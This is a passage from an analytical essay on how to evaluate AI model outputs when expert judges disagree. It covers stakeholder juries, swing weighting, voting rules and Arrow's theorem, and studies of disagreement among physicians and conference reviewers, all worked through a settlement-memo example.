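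Taste may not fully explain the fall in agreement, however. The ratings of the four models' refined landing pages didn't differ significantly, and even judges with identical tastes will rank pages of about equal quality inconsistently. Telling whether such disagreement reflects values or error requires other evidence, such as whether the same judge gives the same ranking twice.

Hopkins and colleagues also say that no model led all three phases in any field. The results for landing pages fit that claim. Claude Opus 4.6 led ideation, winning 80% of its comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro led mockup with 68.9%, and Claude led refinement with 60%. The results for advertising images fit less well, since GPT Image 1.5 led the first two phases and, on one of the paper's charts, tied for the lead in the third at 58%. Still, a designer who wants help with one phase would learn more from that phase's results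 than from an overall ranking.

The practical advice is that models should be reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they disagree. A model drafting the settlement memo would always get the filing deadline right but let the reader choose how conciliatory the tone should be. But the benchmark doesn't break down its results by type of stakeholder. All its judges make creative work for a living, and it doesn't collect separate verdicts from the clients who would pay for an advertisement or the people who would see it.

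### Choosing whose judgements count

Software that detects toxic online comments usually learns from the majority's labels, which overrides groups that see a comment differently. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed an alternative that lets the evaluator decide openly whose judgements to use, and in what proportion.

They started with 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The dataset also recorded each person's race, gender, politics and other characteristics. The method has four steps:

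1. A model learns to predict how each of the 17,280 individual raters would score a new comment.
2. The person setting up the system fills a jury of, say, twelve seats by describing who should sit in each one.
3. The system draws 100 juries that match the description, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
4. The median of those averages becomes the verdict.

The system also shows how each juror voted, how often other juries matching the same description would have decided differently, and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the result.

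If everyone in a role scores alike, a jury with four seats for each kind of stakeholder gives memo A 6.0 and memo D 7.0. With eight seats for lawyers and two for each other group, A rises to 6.75 and D still wins. With ten lawyers and one person from each other group, A gets 7.1 and beats D. Anyone who objects to the result can see that it depends on how many seats the lawyers have.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of their designs. On average, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters. Replacing a standard classifier with these juries changed about 14% of decisions on whether a comment was toxic, especially when the raters had disagreed about the comment. The jury model also predicted individual raters' scores more accurately than the standard classifier, with an average error of 0.61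 points instead of 0.90. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

This method still produces a single verdict, so it falls between separate reporting and an ordinary average. It also predicts people's judgments instead of asking for them, which seems riskier for a long legal memo than for a short comment. Gordon and colleagues suggest medicine and design as future uses but tested the method only on toxicity.

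### Small groups and missing groups

Splitting results by stakeholder leaves fewer judgements in each group. If an overall win rate has a margin of error of five percentage points, dividing its comparisons equally among three groups raises each group's margin to 8.7 points, and a real difference between models could easily go undetected.

Noisy group scores are a bigger problem when an evaluator reports the lowest one, because the lowest of many tends to be too low. Suppose ten groups all value a memo at 7.0, but each group's measured score has a standard error of 0.5. The lowest of the ten will average about 6.2, so the memo will appear to fail one group even though all ten value it equally. The jury learning interface does not use a group with too few members to sample from and prompts the user to collect more data. An evaluator who publishes a table of group scores can at least give the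 number of judges and a margin of error for each group.

Choosing which groups to include is a value choice. A report on the settlement memos with columns for the lawyer, finance director and communications head leaves out the insurer and the person suing the company. That may be reasonable, but the table alone doesn't justify the omission. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately exclude a relevant group or fill a jury with racists. They also warn that a platform might use juries to avoid blame for its own decisions, and recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it.

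Grouping people by role can also hide disagreement within each role. If one lawyer wants to fight every claim and another prefers to settle, their average may describe neither of them. In the toxicity data, knowing which groups a rater belonged to reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, and also knowing who the rater was reduced it to 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Those groups were mostly demographic, and professional roles may predict people's priorities better. Even so, an evaluator should check how much the members of a group agree before reporting a single verdict for them.

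### Choosing one model for everyone

Perhaps the most common complaint about separate verdicts is that somebody still has to choose. A company may be able to buy only one AI model, and it can send only one reply to the person suing it. Similarly, if each group prefers a different version of a model, a table of their verdicts doesn't determine which version the developer should release.

This objection is weaker against a public benchmark, whose readers can make different choices. The benchmark's designers don't know whether a reader is a law firm or an advertising agency, so they would have to guess at the reader's priorities to combine the verdicts. Within one company, separate verdicts still help by showing what each person would lose from a choice, and colleagues can then ask whoever makes it to defend it.

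Sometimes the table is enough to settle the matter. The three stakeholders might see that D is everyone's second choice and agree to use it. But if the only options were A, B and C, the table wouldn't show whose favourite should win. The stakeholders would need to agree on how much each criterion counts, preferably before they knew which memo that would favour.

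## The case for agreeing on the weights first

If nobody writes the weights down, a company's choice of AI model will probably reflect the priorities of whoever signs the contract. The stakeholders can instead settle the trade-offs openly, by a procedure they all accept, and then choose the model with the highest weighted score.

The stakeholders should agree on the weights before seeing any memos, because people can choose weights to suit a result. Once the lawyer has read memos A, B and C, arguing for more weight on legal accuracy amounts to arguing for A. Before that, the lawyer can only argue that legal accuracy matters more in general, and the others can judge the argument on its merits. For the same reason, many public bodies announce their weights before opening suppliers' bids. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a budgeting process in which citizens first vote on how much each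 field of impact should count, and an algorithm then divides the money.

Agreeing first means setting the weights without what people would have learned from reading the memos. A company can recover some of that learning by letting the stakeholders practise on a few trial memos, then fixing the weights before the real ones arrive.

### What a weight means

If an evaluator asks the lawyer how important legal accuracy is, the answer "very" has no fixed meaning, because it doesn't say how much the memos differ. If every memo is equally sound in law, legal accuracy can't help anyone choose between them, however much it matters. Decision analysts therefore ask people to value a specific improvement, or "swing", from the worst level of a criterion to the best. For the memos, swing weighting has four steps:

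1. The stakeholders agree on what the worst and best levels look like. On legal accuracy, a 3 might miss the main defence and a 9 might cover every serious argument.
2. Each stakeholder imagines a memo at the worst level on all three criteria and picks the one they would most like to raise to its best level. That swing gets 100 points.
3. They give the other swings points in proportion, so a swing worth half as much gets 50.
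4. The evaluator divides each swing's points by the total.

Aalto University's *Web-HIPRE Help*, the guide to a decision-support program, describes the same 100-point scale. If the lawyer gives legal accuracy 100 points, commercial usefulness 30 and clarity 15, dividing each by the total of 145 gives weights that round to the lawyer's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Now suppose AI models improve until every memo scores 8 or 9 on legal accuracy, while scores on the other two criteria still range from 3 to 9. The lawyer values each point as before, so the legal swing is now worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, the commercial swing 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and the clarity swing 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The swing weights become 0.28, 0.48 and 0.24. Commercial usefulness now has the largest weight only because the range of legal scores has narrowed.

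People tend to adjust their weights too little when a criterion's range changes. This causes errors if the evaluator rescales each criterion so that the worst memo gets 0 and the best gets 1. A lawyer who kept a weight of 0.7 on legal accuracy would let one point of it outweigh six points on both other criteria combined.

Agreeing on weights early makes this harder, because nobody knows yet how much the memos will differ. The simplest solution is to describe the levels in words and keep that scale even if no memo reaches either end. Yes/no criteria such as PRBench's avoid the problem, since the swing is always from unmet to met.

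Danielson points out in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that many people struggle to state exact trade-offs even when the question is clear, especially with a long list of criteria. An evaluator can instead ask for less information and derive "surrogate" weights from it. In one common method, the evaluator asks only for a ranking of the criteria and averages all the sets of weights that fit it. With three criteria, this gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The lawyer's totals for memos A and D would then both be exactly 7.0, so the ranking alone doesn't show which memo the lawyer prefers.

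### Revising the weights in rounds

After this exercise, the three stakeholders would still hold very different weights. Delphi, a method that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for pooling expert opinion, gives them a structured way to reconsider. Each person privately submits weights and reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the weights and reasons, without names, and each person then revises their weights or explains why they won't. The rounds continue until the weights stop changing.

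The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative person. With only three stakeholders it won't hide much, because the others will recognise the lawyer's reasons. The written reasons may be more useful. If the finance director learns that a legal error could void the company's insurance, they may raise the weight on legal accuracy without caring any less about money. But people also move their weights towards the group's because they are tired or don't want to stand out, and the final weights don't show whether they were persuaded.

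The stakeholders don't have to agree completely on the weights to agree on which memo to use. The average of their original weights is one third for each criterion. If each of them moves just over a third of the way towards that average, the lawyer's weights become about 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18, and all three rank memo D first.

If D weren't available, moving all the way to the average would leave A, B and C tied, so the procedure needs a tie-breaking rule. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the lawyer claimed to care only about legal accuracy and the others were honest, the average weights would be 0.43, 0.27 and 0.30, and A would beat B and C.

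### How far the weights can move

Before arguing over small differences in weights, the stakeholders can check whether those differences affect the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. With weights that add up to 1, the gaps between the first three memos are:

A's total − B's total = 9 × (1/3 − weight on commercial usefulness)

B's total − C's total = 9 × (1/3 − weight on clarity)

C's total − A's total = 9 × (1/3 − weight on legal accuracy)

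All three gaps are zero only when the weights are equal, so any change to the weights breaks the three-way tie. In the table, weight shifts from commercial usefulness to legal accuracy, while clarity stays at one third.

| Percentage points moved | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 6.06 | 5.97 | 5.97 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 6.60 | 5.70 | 5.70 | 7.00 |
| 16.7 | 7.00 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 7.00 |
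| 25 | 7.50 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 7.00 |

Moving one percentage point of weight puts A ahead of B and C, but A needs nearly 17 points to catch D. D comes first under a third of all possible sets of weights, and each of the other memos under two ninths. An evaluator who publishes only the result for equal weights hides the fact that D's lead is fairly secure, while almost any other weights would break the tie among A, B and C.

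### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Stakeholders who can't agree on weights could vote on the memos instead. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that voting has limits of its own. Arrow's theorem covers any rule that turns several people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it sets four conditions:

1. The rule works for any rankings that people submit, and the group ranking never contains a cycle.
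2. If everyone ranks one memo above another, so does the group.
3. The group's order of two memos depends only on how each person orders those two.
4. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Any rule based only on rankings will break at least one of the four conditions for some possible set of rankings. The theorem doesn't mean that every vote goes wrong or that groups can't choose fairly.

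Majority rule breaks the first condition because A, B and C form a cycle, although D still beats every rival. The Borda count never produces a cycle. With four memos, each person gives 3 points to their favourite, 2 to the next, then 1 and 0.

| Memo | Lawyer | Finance director | Communications head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

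D wins again under the Borda count. A memo's Borda total is the number of pairwise votes it wins, so the count ranks the memos in the same order as the Bradley-Terry model when judges compare every pair equally often.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, and a developer could exploit this. Without D, memos A, B and C tie on 3 points each. Suppose A's developer also enters memo F, which is one point worse than A on every criterion, so everyone ranks it below A. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, but A now wins with 6 points, while C gets 5, B gets 4 and F gets 3.

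Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so one reply is to add up scores, which carry more information. The lawyer's ranking shows only that A comes before D and D before B, while the scores of 7.5, 7.0 and 6.3 also show how close the three are. The three stakeholders' scores add up to 18 each for A, B and C and 21 for D. Entering F changes none of these sums.

But the sums are meaningful only if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Suppose the finance director has the same opinions but spreads the scores out, so that each is twice as far from 6. B goes from 7.5 to 9.0 and A from 4.2 to 2.4. D still has the highest sum, but B's sum (19.5) is now higher than C's (18.3) and A's (16.2). The finance director has gained influence just by using more of the scale.

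A strict marker who takes the same amount off every memo doesn't change how the memos rank by total score, as long as they mark all of them. In peer review, each reviewer usually marks only some of the papers, so a paper that happens to get a strict reviewer is at a disadvantage. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that some reviewers of radiology papers consistently gave low scores ("assassins") while others were consistently generous ("zealots").

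A single agreed set of weights avoids cycles because the company then ranks memos as one person would. But the stakeholders still have to choose the weights. If they vote on which set to use while knowing which memo each set favours, they will get the same cycle among A, B and C. Voting before they see the memos makes this less likely, but doesn't guarantee they will agree.

### Learning a common standard from reviewers' verdicts

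*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes how the organisers of a large AI conference in 2013 tried to impose a standard in advance. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria. The organisers preferred exciting but imperfect papers to safe ones, so they told reviewers to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 on one criterion and no 1s. Taken literally, this meant strongly accepting papers that were clearly written but below average in every other respect, and many reviewers ignored the instruction.

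Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the standard from what reviewers actually do. Each review contains scores on the criteria and an overall recommendation. Their method looks for one function f that turns criterion scores into a recommendation and comes as close as possible to all the reviewers' own recommendations. It minimises

total gap = sum over all reviews of |recommendation − f(criterion scores)|

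The function can be something other than a set of weights, as long as higher criterion scores never lead to a lower recommendation.

They chose this way of measuring the gap because, within the family of measures they considered, it is the only one that satisfies three conditions. First, if all the reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, f gives that recommendation too. Second, if one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as good as another's at every position, its result is at least as good too. Third, no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own honest recommendations by misreporting them. The proof assumes that everyone reviews every paper and agrees on its criterion scores, and both assumptions also hold for the settlement memos.

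Under those assumptions, the function gives each paper its median recommendation. Memos A, B and C would each get 6.3, and D would get 7.0. The lawyer can't raise A's result by scoring it 10, because the median stays at 6.3. But if the lawyer scores B at 0 instead of 6.3, B's median falls to 4.2 and A beats it. Under the guarantee, this doesn't count as a gain, because B's result is now further from the lawyer's honest score, but a lawyer who mainly wants A to beat B would consider it one.

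Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from another AI conference, held in 2017, and selected as many papers as the organisers had accepted. The two selections overlapped by 79.2%, so about a fifth of the accepted papers would have been different. The researchers consider their selection better because it represents the community's opinion, but they have no independent measure of the papers' quality. They also suggest that theoretical and applied researchers might need separate functions, in which case a single standard would be the wrong goal.

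In 2022, organisers of the conference series that included the 2013 meeting used the method to find reviews with unusual weightings. Barceló and colleagues doubt that it is ready for such use. Medians ignore some clear differences. For example, a paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 8 and 3 gets the same result as one with 8, 8, 8 and 9. Barceló and colleagues prove that any method that always rewards such improvements, respects unanimous verdicts and never changes its result sharply in response to tiny changes can be manipulated.

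The method has a more serious problem when reviewers give the same paper different criterion scores, as real reviewers do. Its guarantees then fail, and a tiny change in one paper's criterion scores can greatly change another paper's result. This happens because f must never give a lower recommendation for higher scores, and a small change can reverse which of two papers has the higher scores. Barceló and colleagues found that these large changes disappear if the method fits a set of weights for each reviewer and combines those. But a paper on which everyone agrees may then get a different result, and earlier experiments suggest that reviewers don't use fixed weights.

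### Letting models of stakeholders vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept each person's weights separate and used them to cast that person's vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Choosing needier recipients would be fairer, but volunteers might have to drive further.

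Participants came from the charity's staff, its donors, its volunteers and the recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules. When they later chose which model represented them better, ten chose the estimated weights and five chose their own rule.

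The two methods could produce different priorities for the same person. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but their answers to the paired questions put more weight on travel time. They kept the model based on those answers because it was closer to how they worked in practice. Similarly, the lawyer using swing weighting might give clarity few points and then repeatedly choose the clearer memo.

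For each donation, every person's model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. This required another set of weights, for the people. *WeBuildAI* reports that all but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, participants gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors thought donors should have the least say, or be tied for the least. For settlement memo A to overtake memo D, the lawyer would need more than 60% of the votes, assuming the other two stakeholders split the rest equally.

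The researchers tested the combined model on 1,760 past donations. The half of recipients who got the least would have received about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's decisions, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are encouraging, but because the model did better than the staff on both measures, the comparison doesn't show whether it struck the right balance between them. The people who ate the food also had no models of their own, and staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

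Participants generally thought the process was fair, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Stating weights openly can reveal disagreements people hadn't known about. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but doesn't test it.

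### Weights estimated by an AI model

Asking an AI model to estimate the weights takes far less effort than a year of sessions with stakeholders. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) begins with two cases in which equal weights favour the worse answer. In the first, a wrong answer about the capital of France beats a correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. In the second, an answer that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one whose recommendation earns credit under three overlapping criteria.

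Their method adapts a technique that Thomas Saaty published in 1977. For each pair of criteria, an AI model decides which matters more for the user's request. It does this twice, with the criteria in opposite orders. If the two answers agree, the method records a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1, in favour of the more important criterion. Otherwise it records a tie. It then computes weights from the principal eigenvector of the full table of ratios. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them with access to its earlier answers and reasons.

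The model only ranks the criteria by importance, and the researchers choose the ratio. Suppose the model ranks legal accuracy first, commercial usefulness second and clarity third. A ratio of 2 gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, so memo A scores 6.5 and loses to D. A ratio of 4 gives 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, and A wins with 7.2. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio separately for each benchmark. They found that accuracy changed little for ratios of 2 or more, but the choice can still decide a close case like this one.

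They tested the method on six benchmarks of paired responses, with one response in each pair labeled as better. Estimated weights identified the better response more often than equal weights on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once helped less, and on two benchmarks did slightly worse than equal weights.

These gains are modest but consistent, and they are a reasonable argument against using equal weights by default. They don't show whose priorities the estimated weights represent. The method uses only the request and the list of criteria, so if the lawyer and the finance director submit the same request, they get the same weights. The benchmarks also mark one response in each pair as better, so they can't represent stakeholders who prefer different ones. At best, the weights capture what a typical user would want. Yang and colleagues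 acknowledge that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare, and suggest adding comparisons from experts. If a stakeholder made all the comparisons, the same calculation would produce that person's own weights.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* compared expert-written rubrics, half of them from GDPval, with the views of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 for each task. Of the 48 rubrics with enough variation to compare, 10 tended to give more points to criteria that the simulated experts considered less essential. The rubric writers may have set those weights carelessly, or the simulated experts may have misunderstood the work. Asking real stakeholders about the 10 rubrics would help show which explanation is right.

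### Who writes the list

Stakeholders can only agree on weights for criteria that someone has listed. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* compared the criteria that domain experts, lay users and five language models wrote for the same tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts wrote factual criteria aimed at preventing misconceptions and helping people in the long term. Lay users cared more about presentation and whether they could use the answer. The language models mostly wrote procedural checks on the task's immediate requirements.

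A dietitian's list for a meal plan might therefore cover the patient's medical condition but not whether the patient has time to cook. No weighting of that list would reward a plan for being quick to cook. Similarly, if the lawyer drafts the criteria for the settlement memos, the communications head may end up negotiating the weights of five kinds of legal accuracy. Each stakeholder should propose criteria before anyone discusses weights.

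It also helps if stakeholders agree on the weights before reading any memos. In the study, the three sources' criteria became more alike once the sources had seen answers, because all three began writing about features the answers contained. This makes it easy to miss something that all the answers left out.

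## Whether expert disagreement is error or a difference in values

If a lawyer would use a settlement memo and a finance director would send it back, an evaluator needs to know why before using their verdicts. If one of them misread the memo or would have answered differently on another day, the disagreement is error, and averaging more verdicts will help cancel it. If the finance director didn't know that the insurer has to approve any settlement, the evaluator should supply that fact and ask again. But if both understood the memo and want different things from it, the evaluator should report their verdicts separately or help them negotiate how much each of those things should count.

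Each way of handling disagreement does harm if evaluators mistake its cause. Averaging experts' scores hides real differences in priorities, and reporting the scores separately can make careless mistakes look like points of view. If stakeholders disagree because of a missing fact, negotiating may lead them to change the weights they give to criteria when they had no reason to.

### Three kinds of variation

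In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variation between people who judge the same cases into three parts. "Level noise" is a steady difference in strictness. "Stable pattern noise" is a lasting difference that depends on the case, as when one judge always reacts badly to a certain kind of memo. "Occasion noise" is a judge's own inconsistency from day to day, for reasons such as mood or fatigue. Measured as variances, the parts add up:

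total variation = strictness + case-dependent differences + inconsistency

Differences in overall strictness don't fully explain why judges disagree about criminal sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes a 1974 study in which federal judges proposed sentences for identical offenders. In one case, the harshest and most lenient sentences were more than 17 years apart. A few judges were consistently severe or lenient, but some were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse.

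The settlement memos are an extreme case of the same thing. Each stakeholder gives memos A, B and C an average of 6.0, so nobody is stricter than anyone else. If each stakeholder would also repeat their scores next month, their whole disagreement counts as stable pattern noise, even though it comes entirely from their weights. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), who work in Kenneth Hammond's tradition, object to calling this noise. In *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, they argue that differences between people's policies, or sets of weights, often reflect honest differences of opinion and deserve careful examination.

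The book's main argument for reducing variation also depends on there being a right answer. It relies on an equation in which average squared error equals squared bias plus noise, measured as a variance. Suppose the true value of a claim is $10 million and two experts estimate $8 million and $16 million. In millions, their squared errors are 4 and 36, with an average of 20. If both had given their average estimate of $12 million, the squared error would have been only 4, so converging would have helped even though $12 million is wrong. But Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of the book, notes the book's concession that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", which have no true value. The equation could apply to the damages estimate in a settlement memo, but not to the choice between a legally careful memo and a commercially useful one.

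An institution can still have good reasons to remove differences in values. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback conclude that unwarranted disparity before the federal sentencing guidelines came mainly from judges' different sentencing philosophies. The point isn't settled, because a Federal Judicial Center study found that judges' disagreements over some specific issues had no noticeable effect on disparity. Courts owe defendants equal treatment, whichever judge they get. An evaluator of AI models usually has no comparable duty to make a lawyer and a finance director agree.

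### Physicians grading HealthBench answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out where experts' disagreement about AI answers comes from. It analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a particular criterion. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people answering randomly at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the observed disagreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

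The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, so physicians differed little in overall strictness. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8%, because answers met some criteria much more often than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained. The criterion explained even less of the disagreement itself, between 3.6% and 6.9%.

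Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 81.8% as a mix of case-specific differences between physicians and inconsistency. That overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model has no term for how good each answer is. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, the difference between those answers is also counted in the 81.8%. The published figures allow a rough correction. For yes/no labels from two graders, the variance within a case averages half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement of every kind therefore accounts for about 60% of the variation, and more than a quarter of the 81.8% probably reflects differences between answers that physicians agree on.

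Few features of a case helped to predict whether physicians would disagree about it. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. A model that used a numerical representation of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

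Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

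Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. If better-written conversations brought the disagreement rate in cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing down to 13.2%, the overall rate would fall from about 19% to 13%, a reduction of nearly a third. However, the labels for these types of ambiguity explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so they are poor at predicting which individual cases experts will disagree on.

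This is good evidence for writing fuller briefs, but it doesn't show that the disagreements were only about facts. Both physicians read the same conversation, so neither had information the other lacked. They may have disagreed about what an AI model should do when a patient leaves something out, like the two clinicians in the earlier study of missing information. Supplying the missing fact would then settle that case, but they would disagree again about the next incomplete question.

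The HealthBench data can't separate differences in values from inconsistency, because no physician graded the same case twice. A physician who always wants an emergency referral and one who was tired that afternoon both add to the unexplained variation. However, when Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a personal level of strictness on each criterion, the share of variation explained by the criterion alone fell by half. This hints that physicians' lasting personal readings of particular criteria account for around 8% of the variation, over three times as much as their general strictness.

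Another limit is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so a disagreement between them could mean either that one grader holds an unusual view or that the profession is evenly divided.

For contested work, the most important limit is that physicians judge whether each yes/no criterion is met without weighing the criteria against each other. The lawyer, finance director and communications head agree on every criterion score, so a dataset of this kind would show no disagreement among them. HealthBench assigns points to its criteria, but the physicians' judgements don't show whether they agreed with those points.

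### The same agreement rate from error or from taste

Overall preferences do require experts to weigh one quality against another. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,651 pairwise comparisons of long research reports written by AI. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair and could not choose a tie. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 70.8% for GDPval's graders, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

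Lv and colleagues say agreement is lower for the arts than for law because law is more verifiable and the arts are inherently subjective. They may be right, and the Human Creativity Benchmark similarly found less agreement about visual appeal than about following the prompt. But kappa would also be lower for the arts if the paired arts reports were closer in quality than the law reports.

The overall agreement rate of 71.4% is consistent with two explanations. In one, every pair of reports has a better report, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. In the other, all experts agree on 43% of the pairs, and on the rest, half of experts firmly prefer one report and half prefer the other. Both would produce about 71.4% agreement, and in both, all three experts would agree on about 57% of pairs, close to the actual 57.8%.

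How closely an AI judge can match experts depends on which explanation is right. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics, and scores based on its rubrics matched the experts' majority choice 65.68% of the time. They treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound, so they consider most of the gap closed. They are right if the experts have firm and opposing tastes. But if the experts are making independent errors, a judge that always picked the better report would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time, so there is still a lot of room for improvement.

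The study also reduced differences in the experts' priorities before measuring agreement. Experts practised on 20 pairs until they matched the researchers' choices at least 80% of the time. If a report was better in one respect and worse in another, the researchers told them to put answering the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Experts using their own priorities might have agreed less.

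### Two committees reviewing the same papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. Both times, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

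Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, divided the variance in reviewers' scores into three parts in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Quality that reviewers agreed on accounted for 1.28, differences in strictness for 0.24, and each reviewer's individual opinion of a paper for 1.27. Individual opinion therefore made up half the variance that remained after correcting for strictness. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that some of it comes from reviewers giving different weights to qualities such as clarity, rigour and originality. They recommend scoring these separately and letting the committee agree on how to combine them. But each reviewer scored a paper only once, so individual opinion in their model also includes the effects of a hurried reading.

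The 2021 organisers also showed the people in charge of the reviews the other committee's reviews and discussion, and asked them about the disagreements (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In 48% of responses, the people asked said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

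Many of the papers were borderline, where a tiny difference in enthusiasm can change the decision, so an acceptance threshold can make disagreement look larger than it is. The 45% who stood by their decisions after seeing the opposing arguments are more likely to have differed in values. But people also dislike admitting mistakes, and in some cases one committee had found a flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The survey received feedback on only 99 of the 203 papers, and from both committees on only 18.

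Missing information probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. In a parallel survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, although they presumably knew the work well.

Agreement wouldn't prove that the reviewers were right. Among papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between review scores and later citations. They also argue that it may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same ones, because a shared prejudice would exclude the same kind of paper every time. Similarly, averaging scores removes only the errors that judges don't share.

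### A test that separates the explanations

An evaluator can distinguish these causes by asking the same judges again under different conditions:

1. Have them regrade some of the work after a delay, without seeing their earlier verdicts.
2. Give them any facts that were missing and ask again.
3. Let them discuss the work, then vote privately.
4. Ask how much weight each of them gives each criterion.

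Suppose several people decide whether they would use each of a set of settlement memos, and two of them disagree 30% of the time. The results might look like this:

| Finding | Rate | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One person reverses their own verdict | 12% | Inconsistency |
| Two people disagree after getting the missing facts | 24% | The 6-point fall from 30% is missing information |
| Two people disagree after discussion | 21% | The 3-point fall is misreadings and oversights |
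| Disagreement beyond the reversal rate | 9% | Different weights or thresholds |

Averaging would address the 12 points of inconsistency, a better brief another 6, and clearer criteria might address 3. Only the remaining 9 points need separate reporting or negotiation. This assumes that people stay about equally inconsistent throughout, which the evaluator can check by repeating the regrade at the end.

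**Regrading** has the firmest basis in arithmetic. Two verdicts from one person differ only because of inconsistency, while verdicts from two people also differ because of their steady differences. The share of disagreement due to inconsistency is therefore

inconsistency share = reversal rate / disagreement rate

as long as people have forgotten their first verdicts and learned nothing relevant since. In the example it is 12/30, or 40%.

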